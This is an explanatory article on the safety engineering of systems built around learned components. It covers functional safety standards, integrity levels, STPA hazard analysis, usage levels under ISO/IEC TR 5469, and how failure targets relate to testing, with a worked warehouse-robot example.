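# Safety Engineering of AI-Based System Architectures

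## What safety engineering requires and why learned components do not fit it

Safety engineering of AI-based system architectures is the practice of building safe systems around a learned component, a part that learned its behaviour from data. The component is usually a neural network. It might recognise pedestrians for a car or issue commands inside a software agent built on a language model. Engineers cannot fully specify what such a component should do, and they cannot prove what a large network will do on every input. But they can choose the surrounding hardware and software so that the whole system stays safe when the component makes a mistake.

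The demands that learned components have trouble meeting, and most of the vocabulary, come from functional safety, the older discipline behind emergency shutdowns in chemical plants.

### Hazards, safety functions and kinds of failure

A vessel in a chemical plant can burst if the pressure inside exceeds what the steel can withstand. The resulting injuries and property damage are harm, and the excess pressure is a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Because no one can eliminate risk, safety means freedom from intolerable risk. These terms come from IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), applies them to AI.

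Engineers reduce risk in an order of preference. They first try to design the hazard out, for example by making a vessel strong enough for any pressure the process can produce. If they can't, they add guards and protective devices, and they rely on warnings to users only as a last resort. Functional safety concerns the protective devices that have to act. A safety function is meant to bring the system to a safe state, or keep it there, when a hazard arises. For the vessel, it could be a trip that cuts the feed when the pressure passes a limit.

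A safety function can itself fail, and the remedy depends on the cause. Random hardware failures come from wear and chance, as when a relay contact welds shut or a memory cell flips. No one can predict when a particular relay will fail, but manufacturers can estimate a failure rate from many relays of the same type, and a second relay will usually still work when the first has failed. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the specification, the design or the way people operate the system, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If a programmer types the pressure limit as 80 bar instead of 8, every copy of the program will ignore a pressure of 20 bar, so a second computer running the same program would not help. Only a change to the design, or to whatever else caused the fault, removes it. According to TR 5469, functional safety dealt mainly with random failures when safety functions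 were purely hardware, and its focus moved to systematic failures as software took over.

### Integrity levels and what they measure

The more risk a safety function has to remove, the more dependable it must be. IEC 61508 grades this dependability in four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that works continuously, or that has to act more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates, measured per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect anybody.

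| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years of operation |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

For functions that act at most once a year, as the pressure trip probably would, the measure is instead the probability of failing when needed. For SIL 4 that probability must be below 1 in 10,000. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) rounds a year to 10,000 hours, which makes it easy to compare this probability with the hourly failure rates in the table. At one demand a year, one failure in 10,000 demands means one dangerous failure in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁴ / 10⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper limit of the SIL 4 band.

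The upper limit of the SIL 1 band, 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, also separates safety-related control systems from ordinary ones. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats any continuously operating control system as safety-related if its owner claims a failure rate below this limit to show that the risk is tolerable. A company that relies on such a claim therefore cannot exempt the controller from scrutiny as an ordinary part.

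Other industries have their own grades. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) that the standard ISO 26262 defines for cars and the Design Assurance Levels (DAL) that DO-178C defines for airborne software. The automotive grades range from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D, the most demanding.

For airliners, the acceptable probability of a failure depends on how severe its effects would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Its average probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, which is low enough that none is expected during the entire operating life of all airplanes of the type. The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous"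 conditions, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a learned component whose wrong output alone could bring down the aircraft would break the rule however accurate it was.

Rates like these suit relays and memory chips. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic, so IEC 61508 deliberately attaches no probability to them, a choice safety engineers still debate. For software, the HSE explains, the level determines which development methods and life-cycle measures are required. The more of the listed techniques developers use, the higher the "systematic capability" they can claim for their product, and a product needs a capability of at least 3 to serve in a SIL 3 function. Aviation has a similar policy. The FAA explains that engineers used to find design errors by testing a system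 exhaustively, but a complex system has too many states for that, and sometimes nobody can even enumerate them. Engineers therefore rely on disciplined development, with more rigour where a possible failure would be more severe.

So a program is rated SIL 3 because its developers used the techniques prescribed for that level, not because anyone has watched it run for ten million hours. The rating relies on those techniques catching most mistakes, which depends on how well they suit the software being developed.

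### The route from hazard analysis to approval

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual safety engineering process in eight steps. Engineers identify the hazards, assess the risk of each, and decide how to mitigate it. They write the mitigations as safety requirements, specify the tests that will check them, and then design and build the system. Next, they verify that the system meets its specification and validate that the specification suits the system's purpose. They maintain and monitor the system for as long as it operates. The last step is documentation, accompanied in some sectors by formal certification.

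Suppose the hazard analysis for the pressure vessel identifies pressure above 10 bar as a hazard, and the resulting safety requirement is to close the feed valve within two seconds of the pressure reaching 8 bar. A programmer implements this in a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a constant. A reviewer reads the code, and a tester supplies readings of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 bar and times the valve. An assessor can then use the documentation to trace any line of the program back to the requirement and the hazard, or trace the hazard forward to the code.

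Engineers draw the development process as a V. The left arm descends from system requirements through architecture to individual units of code. The right arm climbs back up, with a test at each level against the description at the same level on the left. The method therefore assumes that every level has a complete description to test against.

### Where a learned component breaks the route

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) identifies five places where machine learning does not fit the 2011 edition of the automotive standard. The most basic concerns specification. The standard assumes that engineers fully specify each component's behaviour before building it. A learned component has a training set in place of a specification, and that set is always incomplete. Training does not count as checking either, because it makes the component "correct" on its own training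 examples almost by construction.

Salay and colleagues doubted that anyone could write the missing specification for perception. "Identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement, and an engineer can trace it to a hazard. But no list of rules captures what a pedestrian looks like, and they cited evidence that human categories of this sort need examples as well as rules. Partial specifications are still possible. For example, a developer can reject any detected pedestrian taller than nine feet. Salay and colleagues recommended conventional programming where engineers can specify a function in full. This limits the problem to functions that are hard to specify fully, which are also the ones for which people most want machine learning.

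Eight years later the National Academies described the same gap. Nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan, so the training data will always leave cases out. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that when an input lies between training examples, the component's answer should lie between theirs. This is hard to guarantee with some learning algorithms.

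A neural network is also hard to review because it stores its behaviour in numerical parameters, often millions of them. No single parameter means "slow down for children", so an assessor cannot check the network line by line. ISO 26262 listed 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual units of code. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the unit-level techniques did not apply to learned components at all. A rule against reusing variable names, for instance, has no counterpart in a neural network. Other techniques still apply: testers can probe boundary values without knowing how the network works internally, and they can inject faults by breaking its links or altering its weights. Among the techniques that the standard highly recommended, however, most of those that still applied belonged to the lower ASILs, leaving fewer for the functions with the highest risk.

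Faults in learned components are also harder to repair. In conventional software, engineers normally keep the mitigations for different hazards apart so they can test each one separately. TR 5469 points out that mitigations made through training data cannot be kept apart in this way. If developers add night-time images to improve a component's poor performance in the dark, the new images may also change its behaviour by day, including behaviour that testers had already accepted. Retraining on slightly different data can rearrange a network's internal structure arbitrarily, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

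In practice, assurance of learned components relies mostly on testing, but it is hard to know when they have been tested enough. Testers of ordinary code can count the branches they have exercised, and the count is informative because a programmer wrote each branch to handle some case in the problem. TR 5469 observes that most data-driven AI lacks this correspondence between the structure of the problem and the structure of the program. For example, a simple image classifier performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every picture, so testers can execute every line of its code with a single picture and learn almost nothing from it.

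That leaves statistical testing, in which testers run the component on a large set of examples and report an error rate. Because this rate is an average, it can hide poor performance on rare cases. Learning methods favour common cases at the expense of rare ones, and the rare ones are often the dangerous ones. A component can also be right for the wrong reason. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence for a bear. And an error rate holds only for inputs like those in the test. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital for military veterans, where the mix of patients is different.

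Finally, small changes to a neural network's input can change its output, so testers cannot infer how it will behave between the inputs they have tested. The code for the pressure trip, by contrast, compares two numbers, so a tester who sees it act at 8.1 bar and at 9 bar can be confident that it will act at 8.5. Researchers have made image classifiers fail by adding noise that looks random and insignificant, and stickers on real objects have caused errors in vision systems outside the laboratory. The National Academies found that accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such manipulation, had not risen much above 70%. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist for certain narrow classes of disturbance, but the methods did not scale to large networks. A classifier may also assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so its failures can be hard to detect.

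A learned component's mistakes share features of both random and systematic failures. They are described by an error rate, as random failures are, but they are systematic because a typical trained network gives the same wrong answer to the same image every time. Adding identical copies therefore does not help, and the process that normally limits systematic failures is much less effective for learned components.

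### Why engineers turn to architecture

The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Their proposed remedy is largely for developers to redesign the components to keep a verified accuracy throughout the operational design domain, i.e., the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. This research programme is worthwhile, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to protect people from the components available today. In the same report, the National Academies accept that learned perception will never be perfect and that system design must allow for its errors.

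Salay and colleagues had already argued that the safety standard for cars should require fault tolerance at high ASILs, because they thought more or better training data was unlikely ever to bring the error rate low enough. They also found that learned components have unusual faults, such as a bad training set, but fail in a familiar way, by giving a wrong output for some input. This is encouraging because engineers have long experience of building systems that survive a wrong output from one part.

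Clause 10.1 of TR 5469 states the preference in general terms: an architecture that can tolerate a failure without loss of safety is better than improving the quality of the AI alone. The clause adds that machine learning leaves the principles of safe architecture unchanged, though it makes the reliability of the parts harder to establish. Designers have four main structures to choose from, and they can combine them:

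- A switch hands control to a simpler backup, or cuts the power, when the learned component appears to be leading the system into danger.
- A limiter confines the component's outputs to a range that is safe in the present state of the system.
- A monitor checks inputs for unfamiliar data and outputs for implausible results, and raises an alarm or triggers one of the other protections.
- Redundant channels perform the same task in parallel and compare or combine their answers, preferably with different training data, sensors and designs so that they do not all make the same mistake.

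## Deciding what the AI component is allowed to do

All four structures add cost or reduce performance. Before choosing among them, engineers need to know which of the learned component's mistakes could hurt someone, and whether the design has to allow those mistakes.

Consider an invented warehouse robot, whose numbers are all illustrative. It carries goods between the shelves at 2 m/s, the speed of a slow jog. A neural network detects people in the camera images, plans the route and sends commands to the motors and brakes. About 10 times an hour the robot meets a person in its path. It takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s², so its stopping distance is

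2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.60 + 1.33 = 1.93 m.

The first term is the distance the robot covers while reacting, and the second is its braking distance. If the network detects a person only when they are 1.5 m ahead, the robot will still be moving at 1.1 m/s when it reaches them.

### Rating the failure of a function

Engineers traditionally find hazards by going through a system's functions, asking what would happen if each one failed or acted at the wrong time, and rating the outcome. Carmakers who follow ISO 26262 use three scales, as Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and measures how often the dangerous situation comes up. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3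 means people can hardly avert the harm.

If severity and controllability are above zero, the table for combining the scales is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 requires ASIL D, the strictest integrity level, 9 requires ASIL C, 8 requires ASIL B and 7 requires ASIL A. Any lower total is labelled QM, for quality management, and the function needs no integrity level. For example, a collision with the robot might be rated S2 for severity, E4 for exposure because people cross its path all day, and C2 for controllability because most of them can step aside. These ratings add up to 8, so the function would require ASIL B.

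This method is used to analyse malfunctions, but a learned component can cause harm without malfunctioning. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a car feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. They rated unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible throughout. Yet a gap in what the perception network learned may lead it to accept an unsuitable road. The driver then lets go of the wheel where the car still needs manual steering, even though no hardware has failed and the software runs as written.

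They therefore repeated the analysis under ISO 21448, a companion standard for hazards that come from a function's limitations or from foreseeable misuse. This time they found a hazard that needed further assessment, with severity S2 and controllability C2. The example isn't based on accident data, and they assumed rather than measured that the remaining risk was too high. But it shows that a QM rating is a poor guide to the risk from a component that can be wrong while working normally.

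### Hazards when nothing has broken

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was made for accidents of this kind. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had failed.

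STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a program or a person, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses the commands using a process model, its internal picture of the state of the process. The lander's process model showed the craft on the ground while it was still in the air.

The analysis has four steps. In the first, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the constraints that would rule the hazards out. A hazard has to be a state of the whole system, so "the network misses a person" is a cause rather than a hazard. Naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook other causes. For the robot, one hazard is that it is moving towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance. The matching constraint is that the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person. Another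 hazard is that the robot blocks an escape route.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure. A supervisor gives the robot jobs, the network sends commands to the motors and brakes, and the cameras send images back. In the third step, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways, and the table shows each one for the robot's brake command.

| How the command can be unsafe | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the network |
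|---|---|---|
| Missing | The network does not command braking when a person is in the path | Command braking for every person in the path |
| Given in the wrong situation | It commands a stop in a fire door during an evacuation | Clear escape routes before stopping |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It responds only when the person is 1.5 m away | Respond at 1.93 m or more |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases the brake when the person crouches behind a pallet | Keep braking until the path is known to be empty |

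Each entry describes the actual situation, not the controller's model of it. An entry stays in the table even if another device might prevent the harm, because STPA assumes the worst case.

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could occur. The robot may release its brake too soon even when the cameras and brakes work and the network correctly reports that nobody is visible, because the process model treats "not visible" as "not there". Engineers could change the network's logic or add another controller. In either case, they then repeat the analysis on the new control structure, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes. They also look for correct commands that have no effect, as when the network signals the brakes in time but the wheels slide on a wet floor.

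When a learned component behaves unsafely, the cause often lies in how it was developed. A network may miss crouching people, for example, because everyone in the training images was standing. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that combined STPA with machine learning, and their table lists only two that looked at development as well as operation. They extended STPA with control loops for each stage of development, so that analysts can also look for unsafe actions by the people who collect the data and train the model.

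A network that turns sensor readings directly into commands poses a further problem, because it has no internal parts to show in a diagram. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) studies such a network, which learned to fly a simulated delivery drone by trial and error. The method divides the mission into phases, such as obstacle avoidance and landing, and looks for unsafe actions by adding disturbances such as sensor noise, delays, winds of up to 40 mph and obstructions covering up to half the field of view. The drone is then allowed to operate only in the conditions where it still flew safely. As the paper acknowledges, this gives no formal guarantee, because the drone could still fail in conditions between those tested.

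STPA produces constraints but no probabilities, so it cannot show that a risk is small enough. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more. However, Leveson developed the method, and the longer list of causes may still be incomplete. Much depends on the analysts' skill in the last step, building scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for this step, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

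### Writing down the operational design domain

The wet floor and the crouching person both raise the question of which conditions the robot has to cope with. Engineers answer it in the operational design domain. Under TR 5469, developers draw its boundary as precisely as possible, either as a range of input data or as a profile of real use. They state limits on the environment, the place, the time and the kind of use, and they divide responsibilities between the system and its users. Part of the robot's domain might look like this:

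| Condition | Limit | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Dry, level concrete | Braking at 1.5 m/s² |
| Speed | At most 2 m/s | Stopping distance of 1.93 m |
| Lighting | At least 200 lux | The network's measured error rate |
| People | Trained staff on foot, no visitors | Test images that resemble the people it meets |
| Traffic | At most 10 encounters an hour | The expected number of missed people per hour |

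If a freshly mopped floor halves the braking rate, the stopping distance grows to 3.27 m, and a network that reliably detects people at 2.5 m is no longer good enough. If the warehouse gets busier and the robot meets 40 people an hour, the same network will miss four times as many.

The boundary also determines what developers test. TR 5469 calls for the data to include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, in all its reasonable variations. But if the domain excludes night operation, for example, developers don't need to validate simulated sensors in low light, so the test results provide no evidence that the system is safe at night.

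A narrow domain makes safety claims easier to support, but something has to keep the system inside it. In the hands-off driving example, the car relied on learned perception to judge whether it was in its domain, so one mistake could make both the driving function and the domain check fail. Abbaspour and colleagues would require diverse sensing to confirm that the car is in a permitted area. For the robot, simpler checks might be enough: a light meter, a map of permitted aisles, and a rule that cleaners switch the robot off before they mop.

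### Usage levels and technology classes

Once engineers know the hazards and the domain, they can decide how much authority to give the network. TR 5469 offers a classification scheme for this purpose as an example, not a requirement. The scheme's usage levels describe the AI's role in relation to safety functions.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Operates in a safety-related system, where the function using it can make decisions automatically | The network detects people and commands the brakes |
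| A2 | Operates in a safety-related system, but the function cannot make decisions automatically | A network diagnoses brake wear and alerts a technician |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool helps write the code of an emergency stop |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot make decisions automatically | An AI tool helps write the code of a brake-wear display |
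| C | Has no part in a safety function but can affect one indirectly | The network steers, and a conventional device stops the robot for people |
| D | Has no part in a safety function and cannot affect one, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A network forecasts tomorrow's orders on a separate computer |

The technology class depends on how well engineers can assess the AI. They can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear formula whose parameters engineers chose may be class I. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. For class III technology, they cannot identify such requirements and methods. One component can contain several classes. For example, the program libraries that run a neural network may be class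 I, while the trained network is more likely class II or III.

At levels A1, A2, B1, B2 and C, the class alone determines what the scheme permits. Engineers can apply the existing standards to class I. For class II they need an "appropriate set of requirements", which combines the existing concepts with measures specific to AI, such as checks on the training data. For class III, TR 5469 states that no adequate set of properties and methods was known when it appeared in 2024. A successor, TS 22440, is to follow. At level D the existing standards suffice for all three classes, because the safety function does not depend on the AI. Training has to finish during development at every level except D, where the AI may continue to learn in operation.

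The weak point of the scheme is the line between class II and class III, which depends on whether developers can name suitable methods and show that they work. There is no numerical test, so two assessors could put the same person detector in different classes, and that difference might determine whether the project goes ahead.

### Moving the network out of the safety function

In the original design, the robot's network is at level A1, since nothing else can stop the robot for a person. The network is class II at best. To justify that class, its developers would have to show that the training and test data cover each hazardous situation, that small changes to an image do not change its output, and that it misses people rarely enough. If they cannot, there is no accepted way to proceed under the scheme.

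One solution in TR 5469 is to redesign the system so that the risk no longer depends on the AI, which moves the component to level C. Suppose engineers add a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a conventional controller that brakes when something comes too close. The network still plans the route and normally brakes for people, but the scanner now provides the safety function. Most of the rigorous work shifts to the scanner, which has a short specification that engineers can test against.

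The network is at level C, not D, because it affects how often the scanner has to act. With 10 encounters an hour, if the network handles 99% correctly, the scanner has to stop the robot about once in 10 hours. If retraining lowers the figure to 90%, the scanner has to stop it about once an hour. Engineers can remove this dependence by designing the scanner for all 10 encounters an hour, as if the network never braked. The scanner then has to be more dependable, but the safety argument no longer needs a figure for the network's accuracy. Taken literally, the scheme still offers no adequate methods for a class III network at level C. The developers must still make a case for class II, though safety depends much less on that case.

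The robot also loses performance, because a simple scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet. If a pallet stands 1 m ahead, the network might recognise it and steer around it at full speed, whereas the scanner would hold the robot to about 1.3 m/s, the speed from which it can stop within a metre. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it just imitates the limiter, and the benefit of using AI disappears. Level D would reduce performance further, because the network could no longer steer the robot at all.

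### When the AI only gives advice

Designers can try to keep more of the benefit at level D by letting the AI inform people and leaving the action to them. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes such a system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen is colourless and odourless, and it can burn at any concentration from 4% to 75% in air. If the sensors detect hydrogen at the lower limit, an independent emergency shutdown system closes the valves and stops the pumps. The shutdown system uses conventional logic and no input from the AI.

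A shutdown is costly, so the AI is meant to warn operators before one becomes necessary. Seven small neural networks estimate the size of a leak from the first 10 seconds of sensor readings. A statistical model then forecasts how the gas will spread and estimates the uncertainty of that forecast. The display can recommend slower refuelling or more ventilation, but only the operators can order these changes.

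The system is a proof of concept. Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested it on 32 experiments and simulations of leaks in a 5.8 m channel, and they have not yet built the input checks and monitoring in their design. On test data, the full system's forecasts were wrong by an average of 2.5 percentage points, a large error when the danger starts at 4%. The networks also severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, for which there was little data, so the forecast is least reliable for the largest leaks. The shutdown system limits the consequences of these errors because it responds to the measured concentration, regardless of the forecast.

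Flehmig and colleagues interpret the scheme as placing the AI at level D. But TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. The hydrogen forecast is meant to avoid shutdowns, so level C seems to fit better. At that level, the AI could not learn during operation, and its developers would have to show that it was at least class II.

Fewer shutdowns do no harm if the shutdown system can handle every leak alone, but operators can also trigger a shutdown by hand. Without a forecast, a cautious operator might do so as soon as the readings start to climb. An operator who trusts the display may wait if it predicts a harmless peak, and for a large leak that prediction could be badly wrong. The automatic shutdown remains, but it depends on gas reaching a working sensor, and the AI receives copies of the same readings. A faulty sensor could therefore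 prevent the automatic shutdown and falsely reassure the operator at the same time.

Flehmig and colleagues want operators to learn to read the uncertainty and to act when in doubt. They did not test the display with operators, so their results do not show how much people would rely on it. People can also make things worse by trusting an automated system too little. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes over.

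In STPA, the operator is a controller and the forecast is part of the operator's feedback. Failing to start a shutdown while a dangerous leak is growing is an unsafe control action, and a wrong forecast is one possible cause. A claim that the AI has no influence on safety is convincing only if the plant would stay safe when the forecast is wrong and the operator believes it.

Engineers could create the same problem in the warehouse with a green lamp that lights up when the robot's network detects a person. The lamp is not connected to the brakes or the scanner. But once workers learn that green means the robot has detected them, they may step in front of it more readily, and the scanner may have to handle more than the 10 encounters an hour it was designed for.

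## Setting failure targets and finding out whether testing can meet them

To decide how reliably the robot must stop for people, engineers start from the amount of harm they can tolerate and work back to a limit on failures per encounter. They must then find out whether any practical test could show that the robot meets the limit.

### From tolerable harm to a target per encounter

A failure to stop does not always seriously injure someone, because the person may step aside or suffer only a bruise. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ISO 21448 allows for this in cars. The tolerable rate of harm equals the rate of the hazardous behaviour multiplied by probabilities for exposure, lack of controllability and severity, the three factors in the ASIL ratings.

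Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the tolerable rate of serious injury in the warehouse is one in 10 million robot-hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A person is already in the path in every encounter, so the exposure probability is 1. If people fail to step aside one time in five, and half the resulting collisions cause serious injury, then one dangerous failure in ten seriously injures someone. The robot may therefore have 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of the SIL 2 band. At 10 encounters an hour, that is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per encounter.

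Each factor needs its own evidence and can change with the design. For example, a quieter robot gives people less warning, so fewer of them step aside.

For cars, failure targets often start from the accident rate of human drivers. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, counted 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries on German motorways in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such accident about every 130,000 hours of driving. They suggest an automated car should do 10 to 100 times better.

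They then converted this goal into a limit on perception errors. Missing the vehicle ahead causes a collision only in certain situations, such as when that vehicle is close and slower. In drone recordings of motorway traffic, cars were in such situations about 20% of the time. A car allowed one severe collision per million hours can therefore have at most five severe misses in that time, meaning misses that could lead to a collision with severe injuries.

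### Why accuracy on a test set is not a failure rate

Suppose the robot's network gives the right answer for 99.9% of test images. At 10 images a second it processes 36,000 images an hour, so it will get about 36 wrong. This figure does not measure how often the robot will hit someone.

Most errors have no consequences. If the network falsely detects a person in the next aisle, the robot carries on. Even a false alarm that makes a car brake hard may do no harm. Oboril and colleagues calculated that a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h could cause a severe rear-end collision only if the following car was less than 20 m behind.

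Errors also come in runs, because successive images are nearly the same. Oboril and colleagues compare one miss lasting 500 frames with 100 misses of five frames each. In a recording of 1,000 frames, both give an error rate of 50%. If the robot would normally detect a person at 3 m, a five-frame miss delays detection by half a second. The robot travels 1 m in that time and can still stop in the remaining 2 m. A 500-frame miss lasts 50 seconds, long enough for the robot to drive into the person without braking.

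Some hazards arise only from a sequence of errors. *The missing link* (2021), which concerns safety cases for automated driving, gives the example of a perception component that repeatedly misjudges an oncoming car's position. The automated car then miscalculates the other car's speed and makes a dangerous left turn. Since the component processes one frame at a time, engineers need a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of the dangerous sequence from the probabilities of single-frame errors.

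Finally, the failure rate depends on how often each situation occurs. If 1% of the people encountered are crouching and the network misses 1% of them, it misses a crouching person once in 10,000 encounters. In an aisle with low shelves, where 10% are crouching, the same network misses a crouching person once in 1,000 encounters.

### From a missed sign to a missed image

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through all these steps for an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera films the route as the aircraft taxis, and a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs so that the system can warn the crew. Pai treats the warning as a backup to the pilots' lookout, so losing it counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai takes a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the network and its supporting software, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi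 operations, from an earlier safety assessment that divided this allowance among the system's parts.

The software does not rely on a single image. It collects 12 successive answers from the network and confirms a sign if at least six of them are detections, so it misses a sign when the network fails on seven or more images. If the network misses each image independently with probability m, the probability of missing the sign is

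P = Σ C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at m = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where P is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten would thus be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

Testers then have to measure m accurately enough to tell 0.1 from 0.124. Pai allows an error of 0.012, half the difference, and accepts a probability of δ = 0.001 of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent samples needed as ln(2/δ) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393.

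The weak point is the assumption that errors in different images are independent. Pai acknowledges that successive images from one camera are correlated, but argues that the assumption is used only to write the requirements, and that engineers must verify the component on realistic, correlated data. Suppose low sun makes the network miss one sign in ten in all 12 images, and it detects the remaining signs in every image. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, yet the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the target. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) recommends assuming that errors in neighbouring frames are correlated unless there are strong arguments against it. Testers should therefore measure misses per approach to a sign as well as per image.

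### The zero-failure rule

The number of approaches or encounters they need follows from a short calculation. If the robot fails dangerously with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, it gets through n of them without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a robot at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

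The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Betschinske and colleagues give the equivalent formula from ISO 21448 for the distance a car must drive without failure.

For Pai's target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the rule requires 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. For the robot's 10⁻⁷, it requires 30 million encounters without a dangerous failure, which take 3 million robot-hours. Working day and night, one robot would need about 340 years and a fleet of 100 would need more than three.

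Passing such a test gives "95% confidence". Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this means a robot worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% probability of being safe.

If the robot fails once, the testers cannot just extend the test, because a bad robot would then get extra chances to pass. They can allow for one failure if they decide this before the test starts, but the test then takes 4.74/p encounters, or about 47 million. The encounters must also resemble those in real use, and the robot must not change during the test. Ten encounters with the same worker in the same aisle provide much less evidence than ten with different people in different places.

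### Splitting the target between two channels

If either the network or the laser scanner can stop the robot, a dangerous failure requires both to fail in the same encounter. If the network may fail once in 1,000 encounters and the scanner once in 10,000, and their failures are independent, they fail together with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. Testers can check the network and the scanner separately, each against its own, much easier target.

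| What the testers check | Limit per encounter | Failure-free encounters | Robot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole robot | 10⁻⁷ | 30,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| The network | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 300 |
| The scanner | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3,000 |

This reduction, by a factor of about 900, is the quantitative argument for layered architectures. However, each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad channel, so together they guarantee only 90% confidence. To restore 95%, testers need about 3.7/p encounters for each channel instead of 3/p. They also have to record each channel's response separately, because the scanner is not tested if the network brakes first. Once the safety argument relies on the network's figure, the network is part of the safety function again, at usage level A1.

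The saving also depends entirely on the two channels failing independently. If one cause, such as a person behind a sheet of clear plastic, makes both channels fail once in a million encounters, the robot fails ten times as often as its target allows. A test of 30,000 encounters would have only a 3% chance of including such a case, so independence has to be established separately from these two tests.

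### The limits of testing

Two works from 1993 showed that testing alone cannot confirm that a system meets the strictest failure targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, which means one failure per 10¹⁰ hours on average. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies until one failed would still take 114 years.

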